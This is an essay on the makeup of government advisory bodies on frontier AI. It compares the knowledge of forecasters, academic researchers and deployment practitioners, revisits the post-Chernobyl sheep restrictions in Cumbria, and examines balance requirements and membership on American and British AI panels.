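# Who Advises Governments on Frontier AI: Researchers, Forecasters and Deployment Practitioners

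## What government advisory bodies do and how their members are chosen

Governments take advice before they make rules about artificial intelligence, buy it for public services or respond when it goes wrong. Some of that advice comes from their own staff. Much of the rest comes from advisory bodies, groups that advise a government but take no binding decisions. Britain has such bodies for food, road safety and building design, and since 2023 governments and international organisations have set up many for AI. Records largely show whose knowledge reaches the people making decisions about frontier AI. It is much harder to tell whether that knowledge changes their decisions, because nobody can rerun a decision with a different panel.

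Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier models as the most capable foundation models, which are general-purpose systems that take a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can then power many other applications. Its examples, as of March 2025, included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, but that list is already out of date. Because the most capable systems keep changing, a panel with a three-year term will probably end up advising on systems that did not exist when its members were appointed.

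### Five forms of advice

A standing council, such as Ireland's AI Advisory Council, sits for several years and advises on policy questions from the government, often adding some of its own. A scientific assessment panel, such as the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports on the state of the evidence and usually doesn't recommend policy. An emergency advisory group, such as Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), comes together for one crisis, with members picked for that crisis. A task force of officials, such as the American TRAINS Taskforce, brings together civil servants from several departments to work on a shared problem, so its members already answer to the government they advise. An in-house institute is a permanent staff of government-employed specialists who do technical work themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI),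 for example, tests frontier AI systems.

In practice these forms overlap. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, hosted the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a research synthesis that the UK government (2025) commissioned from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In an emergency, an existing British committee can become SAGE, serve as one of its sub-groups, or remain separate but stay in contact with it.

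### From commission to decision

In September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill called SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked three people to prepare a report: Li Fei-Fei of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Newsom chose both the report's leaders and its question, which was broad. He wanted help developing an effective approach to the deployment, use and governance of generative AI, with guardrails against material risks.

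The three leaders and their colleagues read the governor's request more narrowly. They concentrated on frontier models, as they understood the governor to want, and did not cover AI's effects on work, the environmental impact of data centres or the full range of ways people can misuse AI. Membership can first matter at this stage, when a group decides what to study and has not yet looked at any evidence. A group of labour economists might well have interpreted the same request differently.

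The leaders chose scholars from their own institutions to help, and all 23 named contributors list Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie as an affiliation. Another 24 people reviewed the draft. Most of them were also academics, and none is listed with an AI company affiliation, though the list does not cover consultancies or shareholdings.

The group also had to decide what would count as evidence. Evidence-based policy in medicine often gives priority to randomised trials. Bommasani and colleagues judged the science of AI too immature for such a rule, so they admitted modelling, simulation and historical comparison (with the early internet, consumer products and energy policy) alongside observed harms. This choice matters because several of the most disputed risks of frontier AI have not happened, and a panel that admits only observed harms will have little to say about them. Admitting projections,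 however, requires the panel to decide whose projections to trust.

Two lead writers and a group of thirteen then drafted and edited the text. The group circulated a draft in March 2025 and invited comments from people in other disciplines and sectors, who could object to the wording but did not write the text themselves. The group published the final version on 17 June.

The decision belonged to the legislature and the governor, and Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill. It is hard to establish what their work changed. According to an unsigned web summary of Bommasani and Singer, the recommendations informed the final provisions of SB 53, a later Californian law, including the structure of a consortium called CalCompute. One unsigned sentence is weak evidence, and legislators might have written the same provisions without the recommendations.

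The link between advice and decision is easier to trace in a case at the United Nations. The Secretary-General convened a High-Level Advisory Body on AI in 2023, and its 2024 report proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. According to the United Nations itself, the General Assembly created both by consensus in August 2025. The decision closely matches the recommendation, but we cannot tell from this whether a body with different members would have proposed something else.

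Other bodies divide the same tasks differently. The table shows three arrangements: departmental committees under the UK government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021); SAGE, under the UK government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024); and the UN panel, under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). COBR, in the SAGE column, refers to the meetings where British ministers and officials run the response to a major emergency.

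| Task | British departmental committee | SAGE | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | The department sets the terms of reference; the committee has a part in setting its own agenda | COBR activates the group and is its customer | The General Assembly sets the mandate; the panel may add short briefs on themes it chooses |
| Picking members | The chair, secretariat and chief scientific adviser agree what expertise is needed; the department recruits | The secretariat and the lead department draw up the list | The Secretary-General recommends 40 names; the Assembly appoints them |
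| Admitting evidence | The committee reviews research and can ask for more | SAGE reviews existing work and can commission new research if a department agrees to it | The panel synthesises existing research |
| Drafting | The committee, with its secretariat | Sub-groups and the main group; the chair clears the papers | The panel, without UN review or approval of its findings |
| Publishing | The committee, normally when it gives the advice | The secretariat, with redactions where the law allows | The panel, in a yearly report to the global dialogue |
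| Deciding | Ministers or the sponsoring body | Ministers, through COBR | Governments |

Membership can also matter late in this process, when members disagree. Under the UK government's code, a committee should aim for consensus but should not hide real differences to reach it. If members cannot agree, it should record the majority and minority positions and the reasons for each, usually without names. If only one member has run the kind of system under discussion, this rule may determine whether a minister learns of that person's doubts. Once the committee has settled its position or positions, members are supposed to support the result.

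SAGE may have dozens of participants, but only one or a few attend COBR. At ministerial meetings the representative is usually the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, whose summary has to convey what the rest of the group knows. Under the UK government's guidance, the representative must be able to explain the full range of SAGE's views, including those from specialities other than their own.

In *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice*, an essay drawing mainly on arms control and environmental policy, Gottstein and Matz (2007) list five reasons why politicians ignore experts. Two are political, namely that following the advice would lose votes or that the opposition has already adopted it. The other three are that the advice is unintelligible, that it overlooks considerations a politician has to weigh, and that it arrives at the wrong time or reaches the wrong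 person. Changing an advisory body's mix of members could plausibly help with these three but would do little about the political reasons. Gottstein and Matz write as experienced observers and do not measure how often each reason applies. They also note that many government-appointed bodies have no authority to answer questions they were not asked.

### Routes to a seat

The simplest route is an invitation from the government. Newsom chose three leaders this way, and British ministers use it for the Responsible AI Advisory Panel, which advises them on the state's own use of AI. The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2025) describes a panel of eight to twelve invited outsiders who give one or two hours a month without pay. The responsible minister attends the meetings and has a say in the work programme, and the government is free to disregard the advice. Invitation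 is quick and lets a minister fill a known gap, but it also lets a minister avoid people likely to be awkward, and observers cannot easily tell which has happened.

An open call widens the field of candidates, but someone still has to choose among them. Ireland filled its council through calls for expressions of interest, and the UN panel's call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries for 40 seats. The Trump administration complained that the UN's selection was "nontransparent", the Inquirer reported. Eligibility criteria can also narrow the field before anyone applies. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts AI scientific panel* says that applicants to the EU's panel needed a doctorate or equivalent experience and independence from any AI provider. On any natural reading, the second condition rules out engineers currently employed by a frontier AI company, regardless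 of their expertise.

States can also nominate members, as some thirty governments could for the panel that advises Bengio on the International AI Safety Report. In the July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, Canada's nominee is its own Chief Science Advisor and Brazil's is a university professor. Gottstein and Matz worried about government nomination because the expert bodies attached to environmental treaties consist of government appointees, who are not necessarily expected to depart from their government's political stance. This worry applies less to the safety report, since the nominees do not write the text. Bengio (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes their contribution as technical feedback only, and the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety Principles and Procedures* gives the chair the final decision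 on who joins the writing group.

Emergencies leave no time for calls or nominations, so SAGE relies on existing networks. For risks that the government has foreseen, the lead department and the Government Office for Science work out the likely participants in advance, and departmental chief scientific advisers usually form the first core. To offset the reliance on known contacts, the guidance is to choose the most appropriate experts, not merely the most accessible, and to include a wide range of specialities and people from outside government, including industry. But an expert whom no department has met before the crisis probably still has little chance of a seat.

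### Personal capacity

An adviser who serves in a personal capacity speaks as an individual, not as the delegate of an employer or a state. Members of British departmental committees serve this way by default. They may belong to a company or a campaign group, but they owe a duty to the public interest and must say so if they pass on an organisation's view. The UN panel's members also serve in a personal capacity. On some other bodies, at least some members are delegates. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the membership of the EU's Advisory Forum on its AI Act in June. The forum gives a permanent role to the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and to standardisation bodies, whose representatives presumably speak for their institutions.

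Serving in a personal capacity changes a member's duties but not her knowledge or her employer, so both the British and the UN rules also require disclosure. British committee members declare commercial interests, research funding and other posts, and withdraw from discussions in which they have a conflict of interest. Candidates for the UN panel disclose their financial, professional and personal interests when nominated and, if appointed, throughout their term.

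### Four kinds of adviser

Forecasters make explicit, usually numerical, predictions that someone can score later. Those who derive their predictions from a mathematical model of the process are modellers. Academic researchers work at universities or research institutes and publish findings about AI or its effects. Deployment practitioners build AI systems into services, or run, secure or repair them, as their daily work. Executives direct or finance companies.

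Official descriptions tend to group executives and practitioners together under "industry" or "the private sector", but there are two reasons to count them separately. An executive has a direct stake in advice that could raise the company's costs or open a market to it, while a practitioner, though paid by the same company, generally has a smaller stake in how well it does. They also know different things. Executives learn about investment, customers and competitors, which a government may badly need to understand, but they may never have traced a fault in a live system.

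Ireland's AI Advisory Council has fifteen members, according to the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council*. Six are academics and seven work for or run companies. Of those seven, four are founders or chief executives, one is a privacy lawyer at OpenAI, one heads AI public policy for Amazon Web Services across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and one runs data and analytics at the retailer Primark. Only the Primark post clearly suggests responsibility for systems in daily use, though the head of a small AI firm may also build its products, and one of the four founders and chief executives also describes himself as an AI architect. None of the fifteen biographies presents its subject as a forecaster.

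## What forecasters, academic researchers and deployment practitioners each know

Job titles, such as those in the Irish council's biographies, are a rough guide to what an adviser knows. A better guide is what the adviser sees at work, what they have to infer from it, and how they find out when they are wrong.

Suppose a hospital is about to connect an AI agent to its patient records. An agent acts through other software as well as answering questions, so this one could read a patient's history, draft letters, book tests and perhaps change a prescription. The health ministry must decide whether to allow such connections in public hospitals, and on what conditions. It asks a forecaster, an academic researcher and a deployment practitioner for advice.

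### Three views of the same agent

Anyone can act as a forecaster, but the prediction needs a defined event and a date, such as "a 5% chance that within a year the hospital's agent exposes the records of more than 100 patients". The forecaster can study past incidents, trends and her own earlier predictions. She normally can't see inside the hospital, so she has to assume it resembles the cases she has data on, which is a shaky assumption if few hospitals have ever run an agent. A modeller builds the prediction from parts. If the agent handles 2,000 requests a day and makes a harmful error once in every 10,000, the hospital should expect one such error about every five days. Someone has to supply that error rate, which the modeller usually can't observe.

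The forecaster's prediction can be checked on the date she named. One common scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Her 5% forecast scores 0.0025 if nothing happens and 0.9025 if the records leak. Events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, so it takes many such forecasts to tell whether her probabilities are any good. If the records leak but the hospital never notices, she will wrongly receive a score of 0.0025.

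The academic researcher could be a computer scientist who tests agents or a health economist who has never used one, so the researcher's field matters more to the ministry's question than the academic post. The computer scientist can test the agent under conditions she controls, for example by giving it 1,000 invented patient records, hiding misleading instructions in some of them, and counting the failures. Even if she finds none, the usual 95% confidence limit allows a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, or about six failures a day at 2,000 daily requests. She also has to infer that her invented records resemble real ones and that the hospital won't switch to a newer model next month. Reviewers may catch a mistake in her work within months, but finding one through a failed replication can take years, and some studies are never repeated.

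The deployment practitioner in this case is the engineer who connects the agent. She can see which permissions the hospital has granted it, what the logs record, and whether busy doctors approve its drafts without reading them. She has to infer whether other hospitals have the same problems, how often rare failures occur, and what next year's systems will do. She hears about a crash within minutes but may never learn that the agent copied a wrong dose into a record nobody checked, so the fast feedback credited to practitioners covers only visible faults.

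The three might also disagree about whether to estimate the probability that a system is safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper reports significant doubt among practitioners that anyone can reliably put an absolute probability on such an argument. It relies partly on an earlier study of 19 practitioners, in which no more than two named any one of three quantitative methods as a way to gain confidence. This is weak evidence of doubt, since the others may not have known the methods. The paper still uses one of these methods to make comparisons. On this view, the engineer could tell the ministry that an agent that only reads records is safer than one that writes prescriptions, but decline to say how safe either is. The forecaster could reply that the ministry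 will act on some probability whether or not anyone writes it down. A comparison is enough for choosing between two designs, but a ministry deciding whether to allow either one needs at least a rough estimate of how safe it is.

### Doing the work and being able to discuss it

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) proposed a way to sort experts that doesn't depend on certificates. They distinguished interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field competently with the people in it, from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work well enough to contribute to the field. A sociologist who spends long enough among physicists, for example, can learn to hold an interesting conversation with them about their science but can rarely add anything to it.

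In Collins and Evans's terms, the engineer has contributory expertise in running systems, the computer scientist in testing them and the forecaster in forecasting. On hospital software, the forecaster probably has interactional expertise at best. Collins and Evans argue that scientists have no more to offer a technical decision outside their own specialism than the general public does. A celebrated professor of machine learning who has never worked with patient records would therefore need to learn about them before advising on that part of the question. Collins and Evans also point out that experience alone doesn't make someone an expert, since most people have vast experience of lying in bed but no expertise in it.

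Collins and Evans argue that when two kinds of expertise are combined, only one side needs interactional expertise in the other's field, and that side must take responsibility for combining them. On an advisory panel, an engineer therefore doesn't need to argue like an academic if another member understands her work well enough to draw out what she knows. If nobody does, Collins and Evans would have a go-between speak for her.

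Collins and Evans report a serious objection from commentators on their work, that people can tell who the experts were "only after the dust has settled". Until then, on this view, the parties are still arguing over who counts as an expert, and a sociologist who tries to settle the question is merely joining the argument. Collins and Evans answer that politics moves faster than scientific agreement, so ministers have to decide who counts as an expert while the dispute is running, and people who study knowledge may have a duty to help them.

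This reply shows that someone has to choose, but not that anyone can choose well. Collins and Evans distinguish judging which fields are relevant from judging who is expert within them, and they admit to having almost nothing to say about the first. For the hospital agent, the first judgement is the difficult one. The ministry can check in advance whether a person has run hospital software for ten years or has a good forecasting record, but it can't be sure whether the trouble will involve software, nursing routine or crime. The objection therefore seems to me weaker against judgements about individuals than against judgements about fields.

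### Who is surest that it works

Closeness to the work also affects confidence. Collins and Evans observe that scientists directly involved in a dispute are slow to become certain because they keep hearing the counter-arguments, while colleagues in neighbouring fields hear a simplified version and make up their minds sooner. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, described a similar pattern for technologies. In his sketch, the makers of a technology are quite uncertain about it because they know how it was made. Uncertainty dips to its lowest point, the trough, among people who use the technology or are committed to it without having made it, and rises again among outsiders. By this pattern, the managers who bought the hospital agent would be the most confident in it.

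MacKenzie drew the curve schematically, from several pieces of research, so it is better to treat it as a hypothesis than as a measurement. Myanna Lahsen tested it against climate science in 2005, using interviews and long observation of climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they deal with. The modellers build general circulation models, which are large computer simulations of the atmosphere and oceans. Lahsen found that it is often unclear who is a maker and who is a user, because several groups in different places contribute to such a model and many people both build and use models. She also found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to spot the shortcomings of their own models. Her evidence comes from one field and doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that makers are not always the best judges of what they have made.

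Her first problem applies at least as strongly to AI. The engineer who connects the hospital's agent builds the connection but only uses the model inside the agent, so according to the trough, the engineer should be doubtful about the connection and confident about the model.

Recent evidence on programmers fits the middle of the curve, with reservations. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) surveyed 237 developers, 171 of whom used coding agents. Overall, 36% said they often trusted their tools more than themselves, and 47% disagreed. Respondents with more experience of agents were more inclined to trust the agent over themselves and readier to take risks with it, but they were no less concerned about relying on it too much. Experience may have made them more confident, perhaps rightly if the tools worked. But developers whom agents had let down may also have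 stopped using them, which would produce the same pattern without anyone becoming more confident. Either way, if a panel recruits its practitioners from enthusiastic users, they may be more confident in agents than the wider profession is.

### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

The best-known test of these ideas comes from Cumbria, in north-west England. In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto upland pasture across Britain. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reports that the agriculture ministry soon found lamb in Cumbria at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. On 20 June the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected parts of Cumbria and north Wales for three weeks.

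The three-week ban was reasonable if the lambs ate no more caesium. Lambs excrete caesium quickly, and the concentration in their meat halves about every 12 days, so a lamb at 1,500 would drop below the limit in about a week and reach roughly 450 by the end of the ban. The scientists assumed the lambs would eat no more because they expected the soil to lock the caesium away from the grass. The sociologist Brian Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), traced this expectation to studies of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium chemically. The hills have acid, peaty soil, where the caesium stayed mobile, so plant roots took it up and the sheep ate it again. Scientists had studied how peat erodes and how deep substances sink into it, but not whether plants could take up caesium from it.

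The prediction failed within weeks, and on 24 July the government made the ban indefinite. The scientists had quickly learned that they were wrong, but not why. They explained the failure away as a delay and went on expecting levels to fall soon. It took them about two more years to establish what was wrong with the model.

The farmers knew about sheep and grass. Officials advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley pasture until the caesium had passed through the animals, but the farmers knew that a full flock would strip the scarce valley grass in days and damage the next breeding season. Scientists also tested bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, by spreading it at different strengths on fenced plots and comparing the sheep from each. Farmers warned them that hill sheep used to roaming would lose condition behind fences and spoil the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning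 and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given. One interviewee in *The Health and Social Consequences of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic* described a similar neglect of local knowledge in north Cumbria, where officials relied on out-of-date June figures and searched by helicopter for sheep that were no longer there.

Collins and Evans argue that the farmers had contributory expertise without any certificates, and that the scientists lacked the interactional expertise to absorb it. They suggest that a sympathetic scientist from Greenpeace, or someone like Wynne, might have conveyed the farmers' points to the scientists. This is persuasive about the grazing and the fences but explains less about the soil, because nothing in Wynne's interviews suggests that the farmers understood the chemistry of caesium in peat. Some ecologists told Wynne afterwards that they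 had understood it and had warned the government, but that its advisers, mostly oriented towards physical science, ignored them. People tend to overstate their own past warnings, and Wynne treated the question of who had known what as unsettled. If the ecologists were right, though, the government's most serious scientific mistake was failing to consult the right academic researchers, and a farmer on the committee wouldn't have prevented it.

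The farmers also made inferences beyond what they could see. Many suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear site on the coast below them, and some reasoned that steam from its cooling towers struck the hills where contamination was worst. Scientists replied that the ratio of two caesium isotopes clearly identified Chernobyl as the source. They later conceded that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at the Sellafield site. The scientists had been too certain, and the farmers were right to doubt them, but this doesn't establish that Sellafield was the main source. The farmers' expertise in sheep gave them no special authority on that question.

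The restrictions originally covered about 9,800 farms and more than 4 million sheep, according to *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls* (Wearne 2012), a paper for the board of the Food Standards Agency. Wynne's figure of over four thousand farms is much lower and may refer to a different date. Farmers could sell contaminated sheep if officials first marked them with paint, but marked sheep fetched very low prices. Some lowland farmers bought them, waited for the caesium to clear and resold them at a large profit. Hill farmers who followed the scientists' advice to wait could lose their compensation because they hadn't sold within the set period. Farmers received £1.30 for each sheep they gathered and held for monitoring, a rate that didn't change between 1986 and 2012.

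By 2012 only 335 farms remained under restriction, and the scheme was costing public bodies about £655,000 a year. The UK government estimated the net benefit of ending it at £3.08 million over ten years. The controls ended that June, after 26 years. The caesium was real and no adviser could have removed it, so the bad soil model was only partly responsible for these costs. Better advice would mainly have spared farmers the false promise of a short ban and the losses from acting on it.

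The end of the controls also makes the case for local knowledge less simple. Nisbet, who had worked on alternatives to the controls in the 1990s, writes that officials had kept the 1,000-becquerel limit for years without questioning it. They changed their minds because of a new assessment of the dose people would receive from eating the lamb. Even heavy consumers would get at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, against a reference level of 1. Some Welsh farmers still opposed lifting the controls because they feared for the reputation of their lamb. They knew their market but also had an interest in it, and advisers' knowledge will often be hard to separate from their interests in this way.

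### People who fit more than one description

A company scientist who publishes papers and ships products isn't an academic researcher as defined here, because she doesn't work at a university or research institute. But she may do the same research, with access to usage data that academics lack. If she has also kept a product running, she is a deployment practitioner with a researcher's training and can offer a panel both kinds of knowledge. The panel should ask whether she has shipped a model to customers or run one in a hospital, because these are different kinds of experience. Her employer's stake in the advice is a separate matter, and is just as large whether or not she publishes.

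A government evaluator, such as a tester at AISI, uses methods similar to an academic computer scientist's and can have contributory expertise in finding a system's weaknesses. She may see a model before its release, but she still has to infer how it will behave once a hospital has given it passwords and a backlog of work. When a system that passed her tests fails in use, she learns of her error only if someone reports the failure to her. Unless she also secures or repairs live systems, she is better classed as a researcher in government service than as a practitioner.

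A security incident responder, who investigates break-ins and restores systems, is a deployment practitioner. She sees what attackers did, and if she misses a way in, she may find out within days, when they return. But hospitals call her only when something has gone wrong. She can describe how attackers abused an AI agent's access to records but may have little idea how many agents run without trouble, so she could easily overestimate how common such attacks are. A forecaster with decent data on all the hospitals could correct that estimate, but would need the responder to say which kinds of incident go unreported.

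An executive who last wrote code years ago is harder to classify. Collins and Evans use a third category, referred expertise, for people who manage work they can't do themselves but who once did something comparable. They took the idea from large physics projects, where one scientist complained that after two years the project manager still didn't know what it meant to detect gravitational waves. A manager on the other side insisted that the technical part of running a big project was more sophisticated than laboratory work. Collins and Evans conclude that having once done related science helps a manager understand what contributing to a field involves. So the executive's old programming experience is of some use, mainly in judging people and plans, but it is a poor guide to how the hospital's agent behaves now.

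Governments also have some reason to check an executive's account of how well an organisation has adopted a technology. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), an interview study, found that managers largely presented a programme to raise their organisation's "AI maturity" as evidence of successful adoption. The practitioners going through it were unsure what counted as success and whether falling behind would damage their careers. This suggests that a ministry that hears only from managers could miss their staff's difficulties. The study is about how people experienced the change, so it doesn't show that the managers were wrong about the technology.

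### Which differences are real

The differences that hold up across these cases are in the evidence people have and the feedback they get. Watching a live system, running controlled tests and comparing hundreds of past cases each produce different evidence. Whether and how soon people learn of their mistakes also depends on the work they do. A government can infer much less about an adviser's evidence or feedback from a doctorate, a university post or the label "industry", although the employer matters a good deal for independence.

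Forecasting is the easiest of the three roles to take on. An engineer or a professor who writes down a probability and a date has made a forecast that anyone can score, though only a record of past scores can show who forecasts well. A panel can ask all its members for forecasts on the day it first meets. Members can't gain years of experience with hospital systems that quickly, so if that experience matters to the question, the government has to look for it when it picks the members or arrange for the panel to hear from people who have it.

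## Balance: the rules, and who advises the American and British governments

Official rules for choosing members usually call for a "balanced" membership. This is a vaguer criterion than experience of running AI systems, and "balanced" has at least four meanings.

### Four meanings of balance

Balance of viewpoint means that members already hold different opinions on the question. Balance of interest means that they stand to gain or lose from different answers. Balance of discipline means that they have different training, so a panel of lawyers, economists and computer scientists has more of it than a panel of only computer scientists. Balance of kind of work means that they do different work, such as forecasting, publishing research, running systems or directing companies.

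A health ministry deciding whether public hospitals may connect an AI agent to patient records might appoint eight professors of computer science, four who have argued for such agents and four against. The panel would be evenly split by viewpoint, but its members would share a discipline and a kind of work. If one software supplier funded all eight laboratories, they would share an interest too. If the ministry instead appointed a nurse, a lawyer, an economist and an engineer who all worked for that supplier, the panel would have four disciplines and several kinds of work, but only one interest and quite possibly one viewpoint.

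Outsiders can check some of these more easily than others. A member's degree shows her discipline, and her employer shows much of her interest, though not her shares or consultancies. Her kind of work is harder to establish, because a title such as "vice president" reveals little about it. Viewpoint is the hardest to check, since many people have never published an opinion on the question. An official who expects criticism therefore has some reason to balance employers and degrees first, because critics can count them.

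Deciding how many seats each viewpoint should get is also hard. If the evidence points strongly one way, giving each side half the seats misrepresents it. If the evidence is thin, as it is for several risks of frontier AI, nobody knows what the right proportions would be. It is much easier to notice that a panel has left one side out completely.

### What American law requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups with outside members that give collective advice to the president or a federal agency. It requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in both "the points of view represented" and "the functions to be performed". It also requires safeguards against improper influence by special interests or by whoever appoints the members. The Act doesn't mention discipline or kind of work, though one could argue from the phrase about functions that a committee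 on hospital software needs someone who has run such software.

The Act has large gaps. It does not cover groups made up entirely of federal employees, and officials can avoid it by asking several people for their individual opinions rather than a group for its advice. Under a separate law, the secretary of homeland security can exempt the department's committees from the Act.

Courts have enforced the balance requirement unevenly. In *National Anti-Hunger Coalition v. Executive Committee* (1983), groups representing people on food aid challenged a committee of business leaders whom President Reagan had asked to find savings in government. The federal appeals court in Washington let them sue but upheld the committee, because its members suited its function of applying business methods to public spending. In *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods*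 (1989), the same court ruled against consumers who challenged a food safety committee with no consumer advocates. One judge found the committee balanced, another thought the Act gave courts no standard to apply, and the third would have ruled for the consumers.

Some challengers have won when a committee had no members from one side. In 1999 a federal court in Seattle ordered the government to add at least one environmental representative to each of two committees on trade in wood and paper products. But in 2008 the appeals court for the western states refused to review a complaint from public health groups about other trade committees, because it could find no workable test of balance. In 2020 a court in Washington ruled that a presidential commission on policing had broken the Act, since all its members came from law enforcement. The commission still published its report, with a notice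 about the violation.

Judging by these cases, a court might require a seat for an unrepresented side but is unlikely to say how many seats each side should have. No court based its decision in these cases on whether any member did the work under discussion.

### Three American bodies

A 2020 law created the National AI Advisory Committee, and the Department of Commerce appointed its first 27 members in 2022. They were to advise the president on American competitiveness in AI, the state of the science and the workforce. FedScoop's *Commerce appoints 27 experts to National AI Advisory Committee* reported that the public nominated candidates and that members received three-year terms, with a limit of two in a row. The first terms therefore ran to 2025 unless the commerce secretary renewed them.

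The department wanted members from a variety of perspectives, sectors and places, according to Government Technology, which listed all 27 members with their jobs. Twelve worked for technology companies, seven for universities and six for non-profit organisations or foundations. The other two came from the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation, and BSA, which lobbies for software companies. If BSA's president is counted with the companies she represents, industry held 13 of the 27 seats, close to an even split with other interests. The committee also covered a range of disciplines, with the seven academics alone working in law, psychology, philosophy, management, computer science and robotics.

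The range of work was much narrower. Of the twelve company members, five had jobs in ethics, privacy or the social effects of technology, such as Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer. Three were founders or chief executives, among them Jack Clark of Anthropic. The other four were vice presidents, and two of these came closest to operations: Swami Sivasubramanian, who led databases, analytics and machine learning at Amazon Web Services, and Sayan Chakraborty, who led product and technology at Workday. They directed people who ran large systems, which probably taught them a good deal about failures but isn't the same as running the systems. No title on the list clearly describes a deployment practitioner.

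The Department of Homeland Security's 22-member AI Safety and Security Board was set up in 2024 to advise on the safe use of AI in the services Americans depend on every day, and to help the authorities deal with disruptions that AI might cause. TRT World named ten companies whose chief executives sat on the board, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. Academics and politicians, including the governor of Maryland, also had seats.

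Two of the ten companies, Delta Air Lines and the weapons maker Northrop Grumman, are known mainly as users of computing rather than sellers. An airline that buys AI wants suppliers held responsible for faults, and the suppliers presumably do not, so the board had some balance of interests within industry. But Delta's representative was its chief executive, not someone who restores its systems when they fail. In January 2025, after the change of president, the department's acting leadership ended all current memberships on its advisory committees.

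The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is older and broader. Its volunteer members advise on science and technology in general. Presidents since George W. Bush have re-established it, and Donald Trump did so in January 2025. The White House promised up to 24 members from industry, academia and government in *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025). Trump's order required "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation", as quoted in *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026), a notice from AERA, an association of education researchers.

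Trump named the first 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) on 25 March 2026. Twelve come from business and one, the physicist John Martinis, from a university. The co-chairs are David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (The White House, 2026) called the 13 "the first members" and promised more "in the near future", as *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) noted. In late October, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (The White House, 2026) still introduced the council through its first members. There is no sign of later additions, but there may have been some.

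It isn't entirely clear how many places remain. Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, put the number at 11 in *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*, a Nature report reprinted in Scientific American. But PC Gamer's *Trump's new science and technology squad includes a lot of big business* says that under the order the two co-chairs also count towards the limit of 24, which would leave nine. If academics filled all nine, the council would have ten academics, the fewest on any council since 2001 apart from Trump's own.

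It is easier to see which disciplines and interest groups are missing. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist, complained that the council had no biologists. His complaint became more relevant in October, when the administration's Super Intelligence Force decided to commission a report from the council on AI risks, including biosecurity (NDTV, *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*). Kratsios said the council would focus on what new technologies mean for the American worker, but none of the 13 members comes from a trade union. The 2022 committee had a member from the AFL-CIO.

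The administration might defend this membership using the reasoning of the 1983 case. Sacks said the council's recommendations would ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI, and if a court accepted this as the council's function, it might find business leaders well suited to it. The defence would be weaker for a report on biosecurity and the control of AI models.

### British bodies since 2019

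Britain has no equivalent of the American Act, and its code of practice for scientific committees is guidance, not law. Ministers have been free to change how they are advised on AI, and have often done so.

The AI Council, set up in 2019, was a standing body whose members came from industry, the public sector and academia and served as individuals. The UK government's *AI Council* lists the final 19 members, chaired by Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of the events company CogX. By listed affiliation, eight came from universities or research institutes and six from companies, including BT, Mastercard and DeepMind. The other five were former officials or came from bodies such as Luminate, a philanthropic organisation.

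The employers vary widely, but the list mostly omits job titles, so nobody could use it to count deployment practitioners. The council's task was to support the growth of AI, promote its use and tackle "negative perceptions" of it, as well as to work on safe and fair data sharing. A council asked to promote AI might reasonably include few people who want less of it, and an even mix of employers wouldn't show whether it did.

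The AI Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023, and the government invited its members to carry on as individual advisers. In September the government closed another group, the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, without a public announcement. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*, a former board member said officials had explained that the science department preferred to pick from a pool of outside experts. A spokesperson said the change would bring in a diverse range of opinion. A pool is more flexible, since officials can find the right engineer for each question. But outsiders can't judge its balance unless they know whom officials consulted, and its members may never hear each other's objections. The machine learning professor Neil Lawrence, who sat on the council and was the board's interim chair, lost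 both seats within three months.

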